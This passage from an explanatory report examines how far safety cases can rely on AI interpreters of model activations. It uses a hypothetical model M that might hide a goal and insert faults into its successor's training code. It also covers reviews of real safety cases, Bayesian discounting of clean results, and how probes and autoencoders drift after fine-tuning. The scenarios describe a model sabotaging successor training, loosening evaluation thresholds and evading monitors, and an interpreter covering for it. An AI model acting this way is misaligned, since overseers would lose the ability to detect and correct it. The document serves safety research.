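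| Unless the company trained M until the signs disappeared | Undercutting | Full records showing that nobody used the findings to train M or to choose between versions | A method that nobody used during training | Nothing, if the records are complete |
| Unless the goal is a disposition that has not yet become a plan | Undercutting | A tested theory of how goals appear in activations | Test models whose goals need a trigger | Triggers that nobody thought of |

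The company could resolve the doubts about the suspicious fault, the wrong weights and the training records with ordinary engineering, but it can only reduce the other five. Assurance 2.0 would let it accept those five as residual risks only if they were insignificant. They aren't, because any one of them could mean that M sabotages version 4. The clean result alone therefore isn't enough to support the claim.

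The company's remaining options are to change the claim or the system. For instance, it could make the narrower claim about faults in the training code and keep the human review. The five doubts would still weaken the clean result, but not the review.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports the result of applying Assurance 2.0 to a real safety case for an AI model. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total, and had little contact with Google DeepMind.

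DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it was misaligned. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither.

The reviewers found no adequate support for the premise about stealth, which rests on the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past. As counterexamples, they cited incidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012,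 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's argument was about models that scheme. But the CrowdStrike case still weakens the premise, because it shows that a single change that passes ordinary checks can cause severe harm. A scheming model might need to fool its overseers only once, which takes less stealth than fooling them for months.

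Other findings concerned the links between evidence and claims:

- DeepMind attached test results directly to claims without arguing why the results supported them.
- Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model had to realise that it needed to edit a configuration file.
- The tests mainly examined the model by itself, though in use its tools, memory and instructions could supply some of the awareness it lacked.
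- DeepMind did not define "severe harm", or say whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google.

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, or doubts about the safety case. DeepMind had already named half of them but had not explained why the risks they left were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, a case is incomplete until someone answers each doubt or justifies accepting it.

The reviewers also noted that DeepMind had not used interpretability. DeepMind's tests could not tell a model that lacked awareness from one that had it and chose not to act on it. An AI interpreter might help, but the developer would then have to answer doubts like the eight about M. The reviewers also describe a route to harm in which a model loosens a threshold in the code that will later evaluate its successor, which is very close to what M does in the invented example.

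This was a harsh standard for a document that may have been a research exercise. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, and they praised it as unusually explicit. It is also unclear how much the method contributed to their success. They reported that many of the problems were evident when they first read the case separately, before the structured analysis began, and that the more experienced reviewers saw more of them. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps in a few months, but weaker evidence that they need Assurance 2.0 to do it.

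### What safety engineers think is missing

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues made the broader criticism that AI alignment researchers have borrowed the safety case from other industries without much of the engineering that makes it useful there. Alignment safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. The safety case for an aircraft engine relies on decisions that engineers made throughout its development, with tests as only one part of the argument. They also found a published example that presents evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two, the same fault that the reviewers found in DeepMind's case.

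They propose that developers start by keeping a log of hazards, the events that could cause harm. Developers would try to eliminate each hazard and, if they can't, make it less likely or less severe. A named risk owner would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or put more resources into reducing it. Their worked example covers deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using evidence from before, during and after deployment. The example is basic, and they acknowledge that many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering may not work for frontier AI.

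This order of work would be valuable for M. The hazard is a serious fault in the training code for version 4, so the first question is whether M needs to edit that code. If engineers could write the code themselves, the company would eliminate this route to harm and not have to rely on the interpreter for it.

Some of the criticism applies to safety cases in general. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and treating safety cases as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. AI developers have begun to respond to part of this criticism. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI asks for safety documentation before a training run continues.

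### Can AI write the doubts?

People who build a safety case are poorly placed to challenge it, and outside reviewers need months, so researchers have tried using language models to find defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, one about protecting the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one about a drone's battery. GPT-3.5 fully identified more than half of the 123 defeaters that human analysts had already written for these claims, and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five plausible new defeaters for the drone, including that birds might attack it, as has happened to other drones.

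The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed are more relevant to M. It had trouble with those that question an unstated assumption. For example, one of the collider's safeguards depends on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and the analysts, but not GPT-3.5, asked whether this was the right signal to monitor. M's safety case has a similar unstated assumption if the company never writes down that the interpreter would have reported a hidden goal. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and current models would probably do better, but writing the assumption down should help any critic, human or AI.

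The quality of AI-written defeaters, or doubts about a safety case, is hard to judge. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 of them that two experts had rated on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. The experts' agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the reasons behind the doubts about a car's cruise control, they agreed in 42 of 75 cases, about as often as expected by chance.

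Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the rating and report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The score measures how closely the program matches the experts' ratings, not whether the doubts are sound. The program learned from defeaters on which the experts agreed, so it might do worst on an unusual doubt that only one of them recognised as important. The defeaters come from a 2024 study, so the result doesn't show how well today's models write them.

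Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Patrick Graydon's objection that such work tends to redefine defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in logic. A long list of hazards such as "M might insert a fault" could omit a flaw in the argument such as "the interpreter would give a clean result whether or not M inserted a fault".

M's company can safely use AI to add doubts because engineers can investigate each one without trusting its source, as they can with the interpreter's alarms. But the company has to trust the AI when it reports that it found no further defeaters, or when it decides which ones people never need to see. A report of no further defeaters is another clean result, about the argument instead of M, and a model related to the interpreter might overlook the same things the interpreter did.

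The record should therefore show who or what raised each doubt and who closed it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to propose a standard form for this. The form has fields for each human or automated contributor's background, the reason for dismissing a doubt, the limits of any remedy, the remaining risk and the events that should reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two systems and have not yet tested them with users. The company could list the second examination, by another developer's model, as a partial remedy on M's card for the doubt "the interpreter saw the goal and left it out". It would still have to leave the doubt open and name the person who accepted the risk.

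## How far should a reviewer discount a conclusion no human drew?

If M's company leaves some doubts about its interpreter unresolved, the reviewer has to decide how much weight to give the clean result. The reviewer could calculate that weight from estimates of the interpreter's error rates, but nobody can yet measure those rates well, and safety engineers disagree about whether such calculations help.

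### What a clean result is worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like M, 100 have a hidden goal. The interpreter's sensitivity is 58%, so it reports the goal in 58 of those 100. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, so it also reports a goal in 45 of the 900 models without one. The other 897 models get a clean result, including 42 with a hidden goal and 855 without one. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 4.7%.

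Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds, which are the probability of a problem divided by the probability of no problem:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Here the odds start at 1/9 and the fraction is 0.42/0.95, or about 0.44. If the sensitivity is 0.15, the fraction is 0.89 and the probability falls only to 9.0%. If it is 0.99, the fraction is about 0.01 and the probability falls to 0.12%.

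The two lower sensitivities are similar to published results. An auditor with a natural language autoencoder won the hidden-motive game at most 15% of the time. On AuditBench, the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, which did not read activations, led to success in 58% of runs. But these figures measure how often an auditor named the planted behaviour, while the formula needs how often an interpreter correctly says that something is wrong. An auditor might notice a problem without being able to name it, or name it by luck when it has ten guesses. The calculations are therefore illustrative, and the sensitivity of 0.99 is hypothetical.

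The fraction doesn't depend on the starting probability. With a sensitivity of 0.58, a reviewer who starts at 1% ends at 0.4%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 31%. They can agree on what the clean result contributed even though they still disagree about M. The company should therefore report the interpreter's error rates and let each reviewer choose a starting point.

A safety case needs to report both the interpreter's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, because a high sensitivity is useless if the interpreter raises alarms just as often on harmless models. The introspection adapter had a sensitivity of 33.0% and a false-alarm rate of 15.8%. At those rates, one response that doesn't report deliberate underperformance would lower a 10% probability of it only to about 8%.

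### If the interpreter might be covering for M

The formula assumes that the interpreter reports what it finds. Suppose instead that, if M has a hidden goal, there is a 10% chance that the interpreter is compromised and always reports "clean". An interpreter with a sensitivity of 0.99 then catches only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, of hidden goals:

| Sensitivity when honest | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean result, no doubt about integrity | The same, with a 10% chance of a compromised interpreter |
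|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.58 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.2% |

For the interpreter with a sensitivity of 0.99, this doubt makes the remaining risk about ten times as high, and better detection then hardly helps. If the company tested the interpreter on 3,000 models with planted goals instead of 300, and it missed none, the probability would fall only from about 1.3% to 1.2%. Halving the chance of a compromised interpreter would lower it to 0.7%.

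At a sensitivity of 0.58, the priorities reverse. Halving the chance of a compromised interpreter lowers the probability from 5.3% to 5.0%, while raising the sensitivity to 0.68 lowers it to 4.3%. A company with today's tools should therefore work on detection first.

The 10% figure is a guess, and more tests with planted goals would do little to improve it, because a compromised interpreter could pass them. As an interpreter gets better at finding goals, how far a reviewer can trust its clean result depends more on this figure, which nobody knows how to measure.

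### Four ways to discount

A reviewer could respond to these uncertainties in four ways. The table applies each to M, with a starting probability of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.58 in tests and a false-alarm rate of 5%. To keep the comparison simple, it leaves out the chance of a compromised interpreter.

| Policy | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean result | Main cost | Role it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
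| No weight until a person repeats the step | 10% | Skilled labour and delay; loses real information | Sole support for a dangerous decision |
| Use as a lead only | 10% | Time spent on false alarms | Monitoring and incident investigation |
| A weight taken from validation tests | 4.7% | Many test models; assumes that the tests resemble M | Support alongside human review |
| A cap set by the least certain subclaim | At least 7.9%, if that subclaim has a 40% chance of holding | Depends on judgement; ignores smaller doubts | A check on any case with one weak step |

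None of these probabilities is low enough to let M edit the training code for version 4 without human review. For now, the choice of policy affects that decision less than it affects how much the clean result adds to a case that already has other support.

The first policy is easy to apply to an alarm, because a person can rerun the intervention that supports it. But nobody can repeat the step from thousands of activations to "no sign of a hidden goal", so a clean result would have no weight under this policy. Even a demanding proposal for human understanding doesn't require people to be able to repeat that step. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors pick pieces of an AI company's research and question the responsible team, who must answer without AI help. If the team couldn't explain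 its work, development of that piece would stop, along with any release that depends on it.

The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the process and how the implementation behaves, and to know the findings and their analysis well. But Bodkin and colleagues ask for only limited understanding of a model's internals, because nobody in the industry can explain them fully. M's engineers could meet this standard by explaining which sessions they sampled and how they tested the interpreter, without knowing how it read any activation. Meeting it would stop the company from citing an error rate that none of its staff could explain, but wouldn't make the clean result more reliable.

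Using the interpreter only to find leads doesn't require an estimate of its sensitivity, but people do have to follow up its alarms. If 5% of harmless sessions raised an alarm, engineers would have to investigate about 250 of M's 5,000 sessions even if M had done nothing wrong.

A weight based on tests uses the evidence most fully, but it is also the easiest to overstate. If the interpreter found 58 of 100 planted goals, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 48% to 68%. A cautious reviewer would use the lower end, which puts the risk after a clean result at 5.7% instead of 4.7%. The difference between planted and accidental goals may require a larger correction. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, more realistic planting cut the success rate from 41.1% to 10.8%. If the sensitivity of M's interpreter fell by the same proportion, from 58% to about 15%, a clean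 result would lower the risk only to 9.0%.

The cap applies because an argument that needs several subclaims to be true can't be more likely to hold than the least likely of them. For M, the least likely may well be the inference subclaim, that findings about particular states support a statement about goals. A reviewer who gives that subclaim a 40% chance can be at most 40% confident in the whole argument, however well the interpreter did in tests.

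To see what this does to the risk, a reviewer can use a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

The overall risk is P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂, where P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk without the argument. For M, this is 0.4 × 4.7% + 0.6 × 10%, or about 7.9%. Even with a sensitivity of 0.99, the risk would be about 6%, which is a good reason not to put more resources into detection while the inference subclaim remains so weak.

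The cap is a loose upper limit because it reflects only the largest doubt. If each of M's seven subclaims has a 90% chance of holding, the cap is 90%, but the chance that all seven hold could be as low as 30% if no two ever fail together. The reviewer should therefore still take the weight from tests and use the cap only to limit it.

### Should the discount be a number?

Engineers have argued about numerical confidence in safety cases since long before AI interpreters existed. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for NASA and found that nine gave implausible results in some examples. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce and vary.

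Several methods let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one example, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers have dealt with one of them is very poor. The overall safety score falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, which still counts as acceptable. If the engineers then describe 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the score drops to 0.079, though neither the system nor the evidence has changed. Another method gives 90.0% confidence in a system's safety when the list of hazards is almost certainly complete, and 86.4% when it is almost certainly incomplete.

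A method like this could make M's interpreter look good, because the company could enter high scores for matching fingerprints, saved activations and complete logs that would outweigh a terrible score for detection. Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers such methods need as inputs, and warned that people may trust precise-looking results more than they should.

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, the comparison used in Bayes' rule. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the two people who did this found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". The team published no point estimates in the main text. The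 probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing and applied to actual use.

The reviewers used five verbal grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They judged that the tests gave moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. A reviewer of M could likewise grade the claim that the interpreter finds planted goals separately from the claim that it would have found M's goal.

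*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach that labels every claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. A claim is uncertain whenever the justification for the step that supports it is not known to be true. People may call a claim true only if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and both its source and the method that produced it are trustworthy. M's clean result would fail at least the last condition, so the top claim would be uncertain. That label is accurate, but it would be the same for a sensitivity of 0.15 as for 0.58, so it can't help a reviewer compare two interpreters. Hafver and colleagues had not yet tested the approach on a real case.

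Bloomfield and Rushby answer the NASA critique by having people check the logic and resolve the doubts before putting numbers on what remains. Very poor evidence about one hazard would stop the assessment before anyone could average it with stronger evidence. They also multiply confidence in a conclusion by confidence in the justification for the reasoning step, so if the list of hazards were almost certainly incomplete, the result would be close to zero.

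This deals with the published counterexamples, but Bloomfield and Rushby's method can produce odd results too. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a second method gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%. Adding evidence has lowered confidence below the 95% from testing alone, although the second method can't have made unreachable code more likely. Their method also calls for resolving serious doubts before calculating overall confidence, and five such doubts about M's safety case are still open, so nobody should calculate it yet.

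Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. But they also note that before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger, while engineers had serious but unquantified concerns about how a seal would perform in the cold.

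The main argument for stating a discount is that other people can't challenge a private one. In a September post, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they announce only an overall judgement of a company, others will find it very hard to tell whether they investigated well. Publishing the evidence and methods makes it easier to recognise competent evaluators and harder for companies to benefit from hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that disclosure will never be complete. For instance, METR's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

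This is an argument for publishing the evidence behind a judgement, whether or not the reviewer uses numbers. "The probability is 4.7%" is as opaque as "the risk seems acceptable" if nobody can see how the reviewer reached it. But suppose the reviewer of M publishes the starting probability, both error rates and the allowance for a compromised interpreter. A critic who thinks the sensitivity is 0.15 can then replace one number and get 9.0%. The reviewer and the critic would then know that they disagree about whether planted goals resemble accidental ones, which researchers can study.

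The numbers are also more reliable grounds for rejecting an argument than for accepting one. If generous assumptions still leave a risk of 4.7%, the clean result can't justify dropping human review, and better estimates are unlikely to change that. A risk estimate of 0.12% would justify much less confidence, because it assumes very high sensitivity and an honest interpreter, and a small error in either assumption would multiply the risk.

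### Does human inference deserve the same discount?

Bayes' rule applies in the same way whether a person or a machine drew the conclusion. If a human analyst missed 42% of hidden goals and raised false alarms 5% of the time, the analyst's clean result would deserve the same weight as the interpreter's. Reviewers often trust human judgement without measuring it, and the existing measurements are not reassuring. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway discuss, 31 master's students rated the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student judged the same conclusion twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task, telling sabotaged AI safety research from honest work. Human auditors did little better than chance,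 and the best AI auditors did perhaps somewhat better.

A reviewer still has reasons to treat people differently. A human analyst almost certainly doesn't share M's hidden goal, so the reviewer can drop most of the allowance for a compromised interpreter, though an employee may have other reasons to want a clean result. At a sensitivity of 0.58, dropping that allowance changes the probability only from 5.3% to 4.7%, but for a very accurate analyst it would matter a great deal. The reviewer can also ask a person how they reached a conclusion and check the steps they describe. People may also miss different goals than an AI does, but the company would have to test that, as it would for a second interpreter.

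## When does an interpretability finding go out of date?

The clean result for model M covers one set of weights, which one interpreter read while M did one kind of work. AI companies often change all three. For example, Anthropic published its risk reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview about two months apart. Any such change puts the currency subclaim in doubt, but what M's company has to repeat depends on which of the three it changed.

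### When the target model changes

If the company fine-tunes M, the access subclaim fails at once because the measurements no longer come from the weights in use. Taking new measurements is easy, but it is harder to know whether an interpreter tested on the old version of M can still read the new one, which affects detection and faithfulness.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on two small open models, then tested them unchanged on updated versions. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the only change was storing the model's numbers at lower precision, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method, and about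 one probe in seven ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

If a company examines the full version of M and deploys a lower-precision copy, its findings therefore probably still mostly apply. Cruder compression can do more damage. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), deleting the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B cut the average number of active sparse autoencoder features from 11.4 to 4.5.

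When one detector survives a model update, that is weak evidence that another will survive the same update. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to their chat versions and to reasoning models trained from them. The direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The choice of prompts may explain why this seems to contradict Duan on fine-tuning. Tsatsos trained the probes on a prompt set called XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes were also the most stable, with large drops in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for Duan's personal-data probes. Even XSTest probes can fail. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that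 they clearly deteriorated after a little fine-tuning on refusals.

A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct activations well when its feature labels are no longer accurate. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders trained on base models to the chat versions. Reconstruction was only 7–8% worse, but different features were active. Of the 64 features most associated with harmful instructions in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, only five were also among the top 64 in the chat version.

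A little training can cause this. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task. The activations stayed nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 (1 means the same direction), but the similarity of the autoencoder's readings of a late layer fell to 0.557. The company therefore can't prove that its interpreter still works by showing that M's activations have barely changed.

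Interpreters that put a model's activations into words transfer partly to fine-tuned copies of the model. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles only on original models and used them unchanged on fine-tuned copies. On copies that hid a secret word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), natural language autoencoders built for the original models stated such a word at 14–27% of the positions they read. An auditor would probably notice a word that recurs this often, but a hidden goal may show at far fewer positions.

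After fine-tuning M, the company should repeat the interventions and the blind tests, using test models built from the new version. The inference subclaim is about how goals generally appear in activations, so fine-tuning affects it less unless the company has changed how it trains M.

Repairing an interpreter can take much less data than replacing it. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, the probe regained at least half of its lost AUC or rose back above 0.70. According to *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, adapting an existing autoencoder for Mistral-7B took 5 million activations, compared with 800 million tokens for training one from scratch. But the company has to test a probe to find out that it needs repair, because probes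 fail without warning.

### When the interpreter changes

Suppose the company retrains its interpreter but leaves M unchanged. Access still holds, but detection, faithfulness and integrity lapse because the company tested them on the old interpreter. Coverage also lapses if the new interpreter reads different layers.

It seems natural to retrain the interpreter on every new version of M, but this can make it worse at finding exactly what it should find. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to hide a secret word and trained a separate oracle on each. They compared three kinds of oracle on the models that gave hints most freely:

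| What the oracle was trained on | How often it named the word |
|---|---|
| The original model, without a secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles. They probably learned to leave it out because it was present throughout their training and was never a useful answer. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret. Still, if M has a hidden goal that leaves a trace in all its activations, an interpreter trained on M could learn to ignore that trace in the same way. The company should keep the old interpreter and run it alongside the new one.

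It could also keep one well-tested interpreter and translate each new model's activations for it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes small adapters that let an NLA built for Qwen2.5-7B read other models. A classifier trained to recognise behavioural information in the NLA's descriptions was 88–94% accurate on most of those models, compared with 95% on Qwen2.5-7B. However, the adapters are also trained, and might not carry over something that only the new model represents.

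Retraining an interpreter also makes it hard to tell what has changed in M. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* points out that retraining a sparse autoencoder moves its features even if the target model has not changed. The remedy is to first retrain the autoencoder once on the unchanged model and measure how far the features move. M's company could do something similar by having the new interpreter read the saved activations from the 5,000 sessions.

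### When the work changes

The company might give M a new tool, or move it from working on websites to working on training code, without changing the weights or the interpreter. The fingerprints then still match, but coverage lapses because nobody has examined M doing the new work, and detection can lapse too.

A change in the inputs can make a finding out of date even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold at which the probes caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. With the same models and threshold, the probes caught only 19–34% of the harmful prompts from another collection. Galichin and colleagues found that reconstruction got about 5% worse when they switched from ordinary text to chat conversations, and only another 2–3% worse when they then switched from the base model to the chat model. The company should therefore examine sessions from the new work, set any thresholds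 again, and repeat the blind tests there.

### Looking only for what changed

*Model diffing* compares two versions of a model to find what training added or altered. It could make frequent re-examination practical. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between the activations of an original model and a fine-tuned one on the same prompt. Even with an innocuous prompt, the oracle identified that one model had been trained on risky financial advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used model diffing to study why training GPT-4o on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model and applied it to later versions.

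Diffing tools can report differences that aren't there. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both versions of a model, so researchers can see which features belong to only one of them. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* shows that a crosscoder trained in the usual way can label a concept as new when both versions have it.

More seriously for a safety case, a comparison can't reveal a goal that both versions share. If the interpreter missed M's goal in version 3, a comparison with a patched version 3 would show nothing unusual. The risk of a miss also grows with each update. If each of ten updates has a 0.5% chance of adding a goal that the comparison misses, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. The company can use diffing between full examinations, but its conclusions about the updated model can be no more reliable than the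 last full examination.

### The conditions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 says when its argument would stop applying to later models. Anthropic acknowledges that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so the assessment "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models". The conditions that would call it into doubt include:

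- Anthropic deploys a newly fine-tuned model for broad use without at least partly repeating the audit.
- A new model has at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning as its predecessor.
- A model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 scored 18% with written reasoning and 16% without.
- A study with deliberately misaligned models shows that one could get past the full set of audit methods and still carry out one of the routes to sabotage.
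- Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what a model is doing in a setting where sabotage is possible.

These limits are unusually concrete, and an outsider could check some of them. METR mostly agreed that the risk would be low for models within them, but wanted to add the condition that no major AI developer other than Anthropic uses a Claude model at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the same model more opportunity for sabotage. METR was less convinced by Anthropic's reliance on the good behaviour of Opus 4.5.

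None of the conditions covers whether the interpretability tools still work. Anthropic's example of a lighter audit for a similar model consists of automated behavioural tests, a review of the training data and SHADE-Arena, with no interpretability. Anthropic also exempts small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute, if there is good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour. That may be reasonable for behaviour, but the results from Duan and Chopra suggest that a small amount of training can make an interpreter's readings unreliable. A patch could therefore be harmless in itself and still make the next clean result worthless. M's company should also add up the compute used across patches, since ten patches of 4% each come to 40%.

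The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted developers to state and justify how long a case remains valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that DeepMind assumes that when a model tests below its alert threshold, the result also holds for models developed before the next regular test. The reviewers objected that DeepMind is meanwhile working to improve some of the abilities that the case relies on models lacking, such as situational awareness, because they make models more useful. They asked that the case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

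### When the finding was used for training

Training M on the interpreter's findings can remove the signs of a hidden goal without removing the goal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how fast this can happen when a fixed probe is used as a training signal. The model's activations crossed the probe's boundary within a few steps. Probes that the researchers kept refitting rotated by up to about 90° as the model changed.

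Refitting such a probe may keep it useful as a monitor, but its result is no longer independent evidence. Anthropic stated that it trained Opus 4.6 on none of its test scenarios and on no data for the most serious kinds of sabotage it tests for.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapts a method from self-driving cars. The developer links claims in the safety case to indicators it can monitor and sets a threshold for each. If an indicator crosses its threshold, software flags the claims that depend on it for revision. One possible indicator comes from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which ran 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint of fine-tuning and measured how far the model's average activations had drifted. The weakness of this method is that an indicator that has not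 crossed its threshold is itself a clean result, and may have missed a problem. Dynamic safety cases work well for changes the developer can observe, such as a new tool, and less well for a goal that M conceals.

The FDA accepts predetermined change control plans for AI medical devices. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. M's company and its reviewer could similarly agree that the company may fine-tune M on new code if the interpreter then passes a set of blind tests. But a device maker can usually test an update against cases with known diagnoses, while M's company can test only against planted goals.

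A trigger table for M could look like this. Currency lapses in every row, so the table lists only the other subclaims:

| Trigger | What else lapses | What the company repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A lower-precision copy of version 3 | Access | Sample measurements and a few blind tests |
| Any fine-tuning of version 3 | Access, detection, faithfulness | Measurements, interventions and blind tests |
| Version 4 replaces version 3 | All of them | The whole examination |
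| A new or retrained interpreter | Detection, faithfulness, integrity | Blind tests, and a reading of saved activations by both interpreters |
| New tools, memory or tasks for M | Coverage, detection | Examination and blind tests in the new setting |
| A fault that M seems to have hidden | Detection | An investigation, then new blind tests |
| Training M on the findings | Access, detection, faithfulness | An examination by a method that training did not use |
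| Six months with no other trigger | Nothing for certain | A sample of all the checks |

The main difficulty is that a slow review could end after the company has replaced the model. The outside review of DeepMind's case took three months, longer than the gap between Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Duan partly addresses this by predicting which probes an update is most likely to damage, so that those can be rechecked first. With enough time to recheck 30% of the probes, this method caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler ways of choosing. Duan warns that such predictions can't replace the checks.

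The company also needs a rule for the period before the checks are finished, since every team will be tempted to call its own update minor. Anthropic allows small-scale use of a new model before its assessment is complete, provided that people oversee or monitor anything it can do in the real world. The equivalent for M is to bring back human review of every change whenever a trigger occurs, and keep it until the checks have been repeated. If updates come faster than the blind tests can be completed, the clean result is never current, so the human review has to stay.
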